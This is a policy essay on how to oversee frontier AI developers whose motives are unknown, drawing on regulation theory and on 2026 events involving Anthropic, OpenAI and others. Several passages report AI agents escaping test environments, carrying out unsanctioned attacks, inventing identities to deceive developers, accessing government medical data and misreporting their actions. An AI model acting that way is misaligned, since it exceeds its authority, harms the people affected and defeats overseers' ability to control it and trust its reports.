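# Designing oversight of AI developers that works whether they are well-meaning, self-interested or careless

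## Three kinds of developer and why oversight must assume something about them

Oversight of AI developers is what outsiders, mostly governments, do to keep frontier developers from causing serious harm. Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. An oversight regime is the set of rules, checks, penalties and help that outsiders apply to these companies. People who design such regimes can borrow tools from older fields like workplace safety, pollution control and tax collection. As in those fields, what works on a company depends on why it breaks rules, and legislators usually have to write the rules before they know why.

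Suppose a law gives a developer fifteen days to report any serious safety incident to a state office, and a report arrives on day forty. The company writes that an AI agent got out of its test environment and ran commands on machines it had no permission to use.

Perhaps the company's safety staff reviewed the event within hours and debated whether it met the legal definition of an incident. They recorded their reasons for deciding that it didn't, then changed their minds a month later after seeing new logs. Or perhaps everyone involved knew on the first day that it counted, and the executives withheld the report until after a product launch. Or perhaps nobody made a decision because an engineer's ticket went to the inbox of an employee who had left, and a lawyer later found it by accident.

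A sensible official would respond differently to each. An honest judgement call calls for a clearer definition and maybe a phone number for doubtful cases. A heavy fine would mostly persuade staff to stop writing down their reasons. Concealment calls for a penalty larger than what the company gained from the delay, and an investigation into what else the executives held back. The muddle calls for an order to put somebody in charge of reporting and to rehearse the procedure, since a fine alone wouldn't fix the dead inbox. But the official has only a late report to go on, and a company in any of these positions has every reason to say it made an honest judgement call.

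The official can at least investigate an incident, but the legislators had to set the deadline and the penalty before there was one to investigate. Rubin, in *Images of Organizations and Consequences of Regulation*, points out that a government choosing between commands and incentives needs to know how firms are likely to respond to each, and that legislators and legal scholars often rely on intuition. Legislators can't really avoid making an assumption, since even a law with no penalty for late reports relies on developers' good faith, whether or not its drafters noticed.

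### Knights, knaves and firms that cannot cope

The best-known vocabulary for such assumptions about motives comes from British social policy. Le Grand (1997), in *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?*, distinguished public-spirited "knights" from self-interested "knaves", a term he took from David Hume, who advised designing governments as if everyone were a knave. On Le Grand's account, the planners of the post-war welfare state treated doctors, teachers and civil servants as knights, and patients and council tenants as "pawns" who would take what they were given. From the late 1980s, reformers made hospitals and schools compete for public money, which makes sense if the people running them respond to their own interests. Le Grand concedes that this history is simplified, but he objects that neither the planners nor the reformers had much evidence about what motivates people, and that most of their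 assumptions went unstated. His later book, *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy* (Le Grand, 2003), rejected both blanket views of public professionals.

This scheme has a gap when applied to companies, because it has no place for people who mean well but are incompetent. Le Grand notes that the post-war planners assumed the state's agents were both competent and benevolent, but his own argument is almost entirely about their benevolence.

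In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz, drawing on interviews with regulators and firms, sorted law-breaking companies into three types: amoral calculators, who break a rule because it pays; political citizens, who break it because they disagree with it on principle; and the organisationally incompetent, who break it because they are badly run. An inspector who believes companies are calculators will use deterrence, one who sees principled disagreement will negotiate, and one who sees incompetence will teach. Kagan and Scholz warned that enforcement built on one explanation backfires when the violation had a different cause. Baldwin and Black (2008) caution in *Really responsive regulation* that later empirical work, including a study of nursing homes, has questioned whether these reasons are as distinct as the typology suggests. That doubt seems right, because a manager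 who finds a rule expensive will often come to find it unreasonable too.

Put together, these two traditions give three kinds of developer:

- A **well-meaning developer** puts public safety first and is able to act on it.
- A **self-interested developer** breaks or bends rules when it expects to gain by doing so, and complies when it does not.
- A **careless developer** causes harm through lack of skill, attention or organisation, whatever its intentions.

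The self-interested developer is Le Grand's knave and Kagan and Scholz's amoral calculator, and the careless developer is Kagan and Scholz's incompetent firm. Their third type, the political citizen, is the hardest to match to one kind of developer. A company that disobeys a testing rule because its scientists sincerely think the test makes the public less safe is a well-meaning developer that breaks the law. But a company that makes the same objection might be self-interested, having adopted it soon after learning what the test would cost.

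### Intention and capacity are separate scales

The definition of the careless developer contains the phrase "whatever its intentions" for a reason. Robert Baldwin, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, classifies regulated firms by how well-intentioned and how well-informed they are, which makes two questions out of what looks like one. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, turned this into a working grid for the environmental regulators of Britain and Ireland. One scale is the firm's motivation to comply. The other is its capacity, by which they mean whether it has the information, resources and organisation that compliance takes. The three kinds of developer fall on the grid like this:

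| | High capacity | Low capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing to comply** | Well-meaning developer | Careless developer with good intentions |
| **Complies only when it pays** | Self-interested developer | Careless developer with self-interested intentions |

Carelessness takes up a whole column of the grid. The bottom right-hand corner holds the company that doesn't notice its incidents and would hide them if it did. After much argument among the people involved in the project, Black and Baldwin ranked such firms last, as needing the most intensive attention, because a regulator who improves such a firm's attitude still has to solve the whole problem of its capacity.

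Evidence from American workplaces also suggests that the two scales are distinct. In *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, Scholz (1997) reviewed two decades of his own research and reported that safety improved in plants after federal inspectors imposed penalties, but the size of the penalty had little effect. If managors had been weighing fines against the cost of safety, bigger fines should have worked better. Scholz's explanation is that busy managers had overlooked hazards they would have wanted to fix anyway, and the inspection drew their attention to them. The fines were small, so the finding is weak evidence about penalties big enough to hurt, but it does suggest that a lot of rule-breaking involves no calculation.

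How a remedy fails therefore depends on the kind of firm. In *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, Gunningham (2015) summarizes research showing that deterrence influences rational actors more than incompetent ones. Advice and persuasion help firms that are willing to comply but may be disastrous with firms that are not.

Oversight of frontier AI should not copy the way Black and Baldwin's grid treats willing firms with low capacity. They suggest low or medium-low regulatory intensity for these firms and reserve the higher ratings for unwilling ones. That is reasonable for the low-risk activities they designed the grid for. In the case of septic tanks, one of their main examples, a well-meaning householder who knows little can do only limited damage. Good intentions are much less reassuring when the product is a frontier AI model. A developer that sincerely wants to prevent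 a catastrophe but has lost track of what its systems are doing may deserve at least as much attention as a competent but cynical one.

### Self-interest is not malice

*Should Citizens of a Welfare State Be Transformed into “Queens”?* (2005), a review of Le Grand's later book, stresses that his "knaves" pursue whatever they happen to care about and that the label, though it sounds like "villain", does not imply illegality. A self-interested developer may follow every rule for years because customers, investors and courts make it profitable to do so.

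A self-interested developer can be managed because it responds to incentives. In the simplest deterrence model, which Scholz traces to Jeremy Bentham, a firm breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. If *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of getting caught and *F* the full cost of getting caught, including lost reputation, the firm offends when *G* > *p* × *F*. If holding back an incident report until after a launch is worth $10 million, and the overseer discovers one such delay in four, *F* has to exceed $40 million to deter the delay. The overseer can raise *F*, raise *p* by looking harder, or reduce *G*.

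The three kinds of developer leave out anyone who wants the harm itself, such as an insider who means to sabotage a power grid or a group that builds a model to make a weapon. These actors count the damage as part of the gain and may not care about surviving the penalty, so there may be no *F* large enough to deter them. The remaining option is to take away their means, through security, arrest or the loss of access to computers. A regime that handles all three kinds of developer well could still fail against these actors.

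The border is less clear than that suggests. Suppose a company's leaders believe that whoever first builds a vastly superior AI will own much of the future economy or decide how things turn out for humanity. They wish nobody harm, but their *G* is so large that ordinary fines hardly matter to them, and they may be nearly as hard to deter as a fanatic. Regulators in other fields also sometimes give up on deterrence for reasons unrelated to malice. Baldwin and Black describe advice from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite to negotiate with virtuous firms, deter rational ones, and incapacitate those that are incompetent or irrational, for instance by revoking their licences. That is much harsher on incompetent firms than the education that Kagan and Scholz's typology points to. Whether to educate or incapacitate a firm presumably depends on whether it can learn and how much damage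 it could do in the meantime.

### A company is not a person

A company contains thousands of people, and what it does can differ from what any of them wants, although so far we have described "the developer" as having intentions of its own. For example, a safety lead might ask for two more months of testing when a rival plans to launch in June. The chief executive sincerely thinks the rival is reckless and that the public would be better off if the more careful company stayed ahead, so he approves only two weeks. Nobody lied or was particularly greedy, but the overseer still faces a company that cut its testing when a competitor got close, as a self-interested developer would have done.

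Baldwin and Black observe that the culture of a sector, or the "far more pressing forces of competition", often drives corporate behaviour more than any regulator does. Gunningham, drawing on nine years of research with Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, found that managers face several pressures at once: fear of punishment, fear of disgrace in front of family and peers, a real sense of duty, and the economic demands on the firm. The same company could also be well-meaning in its safety research, self-interested in its legal department and careless in the office that keeps the logs. It is therefore safer to use the three kinds to describe how a company handles a particular duty over a particular period than to judge its character.

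Firms can change from one kind to another. One Californian official in the 1970s had his nursing-home inspectors treat every visit as a potential prosecution, because he thought a home could go from good to bad within a couple of weeks if the staff changed. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of people would obey any regulation, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would go along as long as the 5 per cent got caught. On that view, most people have no fixed kind. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, doubts that Bowles's percentages hold for every industry and period, and suggests that resistance might even become the norm in an industry under economic stress. Resistance might also spread wherever breaches are hard to detect and compliance is especially costly. Frontier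 AI arguably fits that description already, because much of what an overseer would want to see happens inside the company's own computers, and thorough testing can make a company lose its lead.

### What overseers can do, and what "motive-robust" means

Overseers of AI companies now have some tools, though these vary from place to place and some exist in statute but have not yet been used. Overseers can require documents, above all a safety framework, which is a developer's published statement of the risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. They can receive incident reports. Some can commission audits, in which an outside party with access to non-public information examines whether a developer's claims are true and its practices adequate. Overseers can also fine developers and sue them. Regulators in older fields have more options. Baldwin and Black counted more than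 forty enforcement tools in use among regulators in Britain, the United States and Australia, including licence revocations, disqualifications and orders to repair the damage. They also warn that some sanctions are too small to deter and others so drastic that nobody believes they will be used.

An overseer who knew which kind of developer it faced could choose its methods to suit. For people who don't know, Le Grand proposes "robust" policies, which work whatever the truth about motives. His favourite example involves family doctors' surgeries in Britain. The health service covered roughly the interest on a mortgage for doctors who bought new premises, and paid up to two-thirds of the capital cost when doctors improved premises they owned. This gave both altruistic doctors ("knights") and self-interested ones ("knaves") a reason to invest, since the spending improved rooms for patients and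 made the building more valuable. A 1992 survey found spending of about £6,500 a year per doctor through these schemes, compared with £620 on surgeries in health centres. The gap fits Le Grand's argument but doesn't prove it, because a generous subsidy would raise spending whatever the doctors' motives.

The scheme also does nothing about the doctor who hires a bad builder. Le Grand's robustness covers only intention, and AI oversight needs it to cover capacity as well. A regime is *motive-robust* if it gives acceptable results whether a developer is well-meaning, self-interested or careless. The standard is only "acceptable" because a regime designed for a developer of known character would usually be cheaper or stricter in the right places. In the case of the late report, a motive-robust rule would have to keep honest staff willing to raise doubtful cases early, make concealment worse for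 executives than disclosure, and give someone outside the company a way to notice when a report that was due has not arrived.

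## The case for presuming good faith

An overseer who presumes good faith tells developers what outcome the public wants, leaves the method to them, and mostly believes what they report. Le Grand (2010), in *Knights and knaves return*, counts trust as one of four ways to run a public service. The others are mistrust, giving users a voice and giving them a choice of provider. For companies that stand to make fortunes from AI, trust may sound like the worst of the four, but the argument for it is better than that:

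1. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do.
2. Detailed rules about frontier AI go out of date within months.
3. Overseers therefore depend on what developers choose to tell them, and people tell more to an overseer who trusts them.
4. Trust makes people try to deserve it.

If all of this holds, an overseer who starts with trust will learn more about the dangers and see better behaviour than one who starts with threats.

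The gap in knowledge between developers and overseers is hard to dispute. A developer has the model before outsiders do, along with the training records and failed experiments, and may still not know what it has built. Anthropic (2026), in a post introducing the third version of its safety framework, wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. A regulator would have had even less evidence. The same gap would help a company that wanted to deceive its overseer, so it supports trust only in combination with the other premises.

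Rules do age quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first framework in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic replaced the framework that month, and the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. No legislature works that fast, but a rule that a company can rewrite every few weeks doesn't bind the company very tightly.

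Overseers need to hear admissions like Anthropic's about its biology tests, and companies have less reason to publish them if they expect a regulator to use them as evidence against them. One admission proves little about companies in general. Hospitals and chemical firms have a longer record than AI companies of how this expectation affects candour.

### Getting good conduct out of vanity

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in "The Cunning of Trust" (1995) that trusting people can make them trustworthy, even if they aren't especially good. Suppose an official could send inspectors into a company to look for unreported incidents, but instead announces that she will rely on the company to report them. This shows the company and everyone watching that she thinks well of it. Most people like others to think well of them. If the executives hide an incident and it comes out, they publicly lose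 her good opinion, so they have a reason to report it even if they don't care about public safety.

Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, distinguishes two grounds an official might have for trusting executives. She might believe that they are trustworthy, or that they want esteem and will respond to the good opinion her trust conveys. The second ground is cunning because it uses their vanity to get honest conduct. She can't tell them this, though, because her reliance flatters them only if it looks like respect.

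This works only in the right institutional setting. For a company and its overseer, the argument needs at least these conditions:

- The people running the company care what the overseer or the wider public thinks of them.
- The overseer has a real choice about whether to trust.
- Outsiders can see, sooner or later, whether the company kept faith.
- The audience admires restraint and thinks less of a company that cheats.

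Heavy penalties might also undermine the effect, since onlookers would attribute good behaviour to fear. Experiments on crowding out provide evidence on whether control weakens people's own wish to do right.

AI executives seem to care about their reputations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on safety and sends them a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, who said companies had shown almost no interest at first. Five of nine completed the latest survey, which Tegmark took as a sign "that they care".

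It is less clear that anyone has chosen to trust AI companies. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that the public has to rely on companies' good intentions because governments lack a framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Relying on companies for that reason doesn't express a good opinion of them. So a government that wanted to use Pettit's mechanism on AI companies might first have to acquire the power to inspect them, so that choosing not to use it would show trust.

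The biggest problem is that the public often can't see whether companies keep their promises. In 2024 a group of technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a set of pledges about deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that several signatories reported no progress, and that outsiders often couldn't verify the progress that others reported. Companies gained public goodwill by signing, and afterwards nobody could make them account for what they had done. Pettit's mechanism works only if goodwill depends on what companies do after they sign. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly send information to private recipients. A confidential report can still lower a company's standing with the officials who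 read it, but not with the wider public.

The audience may also want the wrong thing. When OpenAI held back a model in September 2026, Jackson writes, users promised to switch to a competitor. Frank and Pettit concede in *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* that esteem may have considerable difficulty taking hold among competing commercial firms. They suggest making the firm's staff more like a profession, bringing the people it affects into its deliberations, publishing internal deliberations after a delay, and having senior leaders commit themselves in public. AI executives already make many public commitments, so publishing the minutes of a release decision a year later would be a harder test for them.

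### A regime built on promises

Much of the early oversight of frontier AI relied on voluntary commitments. In July 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

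Government institutes also test models, by agreement with the companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. In September 2026, as Jackson recounts, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and had invented identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI had already released the model. An institute that tests by invitation can publish such findings but can't take a model off the market.

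A trusting regime might also include safe harbours, which are promises that a company won't face legal penalties for an activity if it meets stated conditions. A safe harbour could protect a developer that promptly reports its own mistakes. A prominent proposal in 2026 was for a safe harbour from antitrust law, because developers wanted to talk to each other about slowing down.

### How many promises did companies keep?

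In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then checked each of the 16 signatories against these indicators, using documents the company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point on an indicator only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

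The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off for evidence. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, and some of the signatories barely develop models. The scores could also give companies too much credit, since nobody knows what they would have done without signing. Still, more than a year after most of the companies made these promises, an outsider relying on what they had published couldn't confirm that they had kept about half of them. That is nearly as bad for Pettit's argument as a breach, because a company can't earn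 esteem for conduct that nobody can see.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and each scored at least 60 per cent. Perhaps membership makes companies care more about their standing with their peers, or perhaps big companies with large safety teams both join forums and publish more documents.

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their practices rather than their promises. Seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and survey answers gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to Axios, the bottom four companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the survey. That may have lowered their grades. Axios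 also notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panellists share its worries. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly.

The panel's most damaging finding depends little on how strictly anyone grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all signed the Seoul commitments two years before, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds.

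### OpenAI holds back a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes a statement that the model had fallen short on safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within the scope of its authority and one about reporting its actions.

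OpenAI's own staff found the problem, and the company gave up a launch on the eve of its annual developer event. This is about as strong as evidence of good faith gets. Jackson gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit and doubts that the decision was a publicity stunt, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But a self-interested company might have done the same. Jackson describes many incidents that year in which OpenAI's agents had targeted outside organisations, and another incident could have hurt the company more than a delayed launch.

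The public also hears about the models that companies hold back, but not about those they should have held back. Jackson notes that the same company seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control.

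### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original framework consisted of if-then commitments, under which a model that reached a certain level of capability had to have matching safeguards in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, have since argued over whether such commitments ever meant pausing alone while others carried on. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, describes the original simply as a commitment to pause.

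Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results didn't persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. The research institute RAND had described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that doing so would have undermined the point of the policy.

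The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a published list of safety goals, which Anthropic calls nonbinding and promises to grade itself on. It also adds risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. At the time, Anthropic's models did not yet trigger that review.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who was blunter about competition and saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also cites a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". That comparison works against the board member's point, because Ulysses had himself tied to the mast knowing he would want to get loose later.

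It's hard to tell from the change what kind of developer Anthropic is. A well-meaning company that had learned its pledge was unworkable would have said so publicly and early, as Anthropic did, but a self-interested company would have dropped the pledge when keeping it looked likely to become expensive, and would have had every reason to give the same explanation. Either way, an overseer who had relied on the pledge can no longer do so.

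### Slowing down alone, or together

Suppose two developers could each launch a model now but need three more months to test it properly. Both would prefer that both wait. But if only one waits, it loses customers, revenue for its next model and influence over future rules. So each launches unless it is fairly sure that the other will wait. Even well-meaning developers face this problem, like the chief executive who cut testing to stay ahead of a rival he thought reckless. Anthropic similarly argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

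The argument is sound within limits, but it can excuse almost anything, because every developer can name a rival it considers more reckless and none has to show how much its lead improves safety.

Developers could solve this by agreeing to wait, but agreements between rivals to hold back a product are highly suspect under antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would dictate leaves consumers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says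 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs object to rivals arranging a slowdown among themselves, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. As evidence that the arrangement began earlier, they cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Their case therefore relies partly on the same pressure that makes it so hard for a company to slow down by itself.

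Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work needn't wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

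Antitrust experts took a milder view when a business lobby, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked them about it for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most rejected a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says how it views a proposed collaboration. One expert recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law lets agencies trade off competition against safety at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. A society of professional engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering endangers the public, and the Court rejected that argument.

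### What defenders can say back

A defender of good faith can accept most of this record and blame the design of the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that have precise criteria for fulfilment, fit each company's business, and include a way for the public to check them, such as a report six months after signing. None of this requires presuming that companies cheat. It would supply the visibility that Pettit's mechanism needs, and companies with something to be proud of should welcome it. This is a good reply, but it makes trust depend on somebody checking, and a company that reports on itself can still leave things out.

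Defenders can also point to what voluntary frameworks achieved. Anthropic says that its own framework pushed it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the idea when they made such frameworks compulsory. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but its rivals did publish frameworks, and legislators did copy the idea. Companies experimented with the rules before anyone else knew what to write, and Wang and colleagues also count the freedom to try different approaches among the advantages of voluntary measures.

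On competition, defenders have two replies. The first is that companies have more room to cooperate than they think. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes already offer some protection for joint safety work. The second is that a company that races because its rivals are racing hasn't shown bad faith, and would gladly slow down if everyone had to. Altman has welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, which fits that description. But such a framework would have to bind the developers who are behind and want to catch up, and Jackson expects them to have huge incentives to push through safety concerns, so a well-meaning company can wait without being overtaken only if someone is prepared to stop the others.

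## The case for presuming self-interest

Rules that stop reckless rivals have to work on companies that would rather not obey them. David Hume thought governments should write all their rules that way. In 1742 he repeated political writers' maxim that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only about his private interest. Otherwise, he wrote, people's only protection is their rulers' goodwill, which is no protection at all. An overseer who follows Hume treats every AI developer as self-interested and tries to make obeying the rules serve the developer's interests.

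Hume found it strange that the maxim that everyone should be presumed a knave could be true in politics but "false in fact", as Farrant and Paganelli (2005) recount in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*. His explanation was that people behave worse in groups. He called honour "a great check upon mankind", but thought it mostly stopped working on people who act for a party. Farrant and Paganelli explain this in terms of reputation. A trader who cheats a customer loses his own reputation, but if someone in a group of *n* people cheats and outsiders can't tell who did it, the whole group loses standing and the culprit bears only 1/*n* of the loss. In a company of 3,000 people, a manager who accepts an unfinished test bears a three-thousandth of the loss and may get a bonus. Pettit's plan to govern companies through their wish for esteem has the same problem.

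The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who revived Hume's maxim in the 1980s, gave another argument for it that holds even if knaves are uncommon. They assumed that harm grows faster than the departure from good conduct. For example, if harm equals the square of the departure, and nine developers depart by one unit and a tenth by ten, the tenth causes 100 of the 109 units of harm. A lawmaker who planned for the average departure, 1.9 units, would expect 3.6 units of harm per developer, when the true average is 10.9. So lawmakers should write rules for the worst developer, even if most are decent.

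A lawmaker also risks more by assuming that people are angels than by assuming they are knaves. Farrant and Paganelli note that rules written for knaves are unnecessary or somewhat inefficient if people turn out to be angels, but the losses are large if rules were written for angels and people turn out to be knaves.

### Do AI companies fit the argument?

AI companies have drifted in roughly the way Hume would expect. Besides the weakened pledges to pause, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed these policies between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence partnerships. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about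 safety (Fortune, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

None of this proves that the people involved became selfish. An executive might sincerely decide that democracies need AI in their armed forces. There are also counterexamples, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who often criticises the company, credits it with bold stands taken at substantial cost. Hume's point about shared blame probably applies more to AI companies' staff than to their chief executives, who are famous enough to be blamed personally. The evidence supports a claim that is weaker than Hume's maxim but perhaps strong enough for an overseer, namely that developers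 tend to weaken or abandon commitments when keeping them becomes expensive.

The assumption about harm fits some duties much better than others. If thieves copy a model's weights, nobody can get them back, and a model with a dangerous flaw may be running in thousands of companies before anyone notices. In cases like these, harm could easily grow faster than the lapse that caused it. Reporting a trivial bug late does little harm. It makes sense to design for the worst case where harm can outgrow the lapse, and to be less strict elsewhere.

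The argument also assumes that excessive strictness does little harm. It might do more if strict rules delay useful medicines or hand the lead to a developer outside the overseer's reach. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) argue in *Trusting Constitutions* that laws written for knaves can also wear away the civic virtue that makes most people comply. Finally, the arithmetic of the ten developers doesn't establish motive, since the tenth might be careless rather than self-interested.

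### What it takes to deter a developer

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker built the modern theory of deterrence on Bentham's comparison. In this comparison, a company complies if *p* × *F*, its chance of getting caught times what it would lose if caught, is greater than *G*, its gain from the breach.

If a developer can make $300 million by launching before it has finished the required tests, and the overseer catches one such breach in five, *F* must exceed $1.5 billion. If the overseer catches two in five, *F* only has to exceed $750 million. Lawmakers are often tempted to raise *F* rather than hire more inspectors, because inspectors need salaries and writing a larger penalty into a statute costs nothing.

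Real people don't follow the formula closely. Frey and colleagues report that in Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978, neither the frequency of audits nor the size of fines had a statistically significant effect on how much income people hid. People did hide less where audits were more frequent, but that estimate narrowly missed significance. Companies with finance departments presumably calculate more than Swiss taxpayers did, but they may not follow the formula closely either, since Scholz found that larger safety fines made little difference to American plants.

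In AI, *p* may be low, because overseers who can only write letters will detect only what a company chooses to tell them. In August 2026 Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. He asked, among other things, how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, meaning the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had withheld the logs he wanted and hadn't fully answered most of his questions. This is only Casar's side of the dispute.

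The formula also works poorly when the stakes are very large, first because a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a start-up worth $5 billion can skip a $200 million safety programme, but skipping it creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the public $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so for society the programme is well worth its price. But the start-up can't lose more than $5 billion. Even if a court were certain to hold it responsible, it would expect to lose only $5 million by skipping the programme. The law professor Steven Shavell analysed this kind of case in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

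The biggest developers can pay far more than that. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised over $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But most of such a valuation reflects expected future profit, and that value would probably disappear after a catastrophe, just when the victims needed the money.

Irreversible harm is harder to deter, because no payment undoes it and, in the extreme case, nobody would be left to collect. The overseer then has to penalise the risk-taking itself, whether or not an accident follows. If it fines the start-up for skipping the safety programme and catches half of all such breaches, any fine above $400 million is enough, and the start-up can afford to pay it. But the overseer must know beforehand which precautions matter, and developers know more about that than governments do. To get round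 this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster. The added damages would reflect the disaster that didn't happen.

Races raise *G*, the gain from a breach. If a company thinks winning is worth $2 trillion, and skipping tests raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, then skipping them is worth $20 billion to it. An overseer who catches half of such breaches would need a penalty above $40 billion to deter them. Companies know that few governments would impose that for missing tests.

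Penalizing the company with delays might work better. Suppose that skipping the tests saves three months, and the overseer, which again catches half of all breaches, suspends the model when it finds one. If suspensions last longer than six months, a company that skips the tests loses more of its lead on average than it gains, however valuable the prize is. This fails if the winner gets so far ahead, or so powerful, that the overseer can no longer suspend anything.

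### Setting self-interest against self-interest

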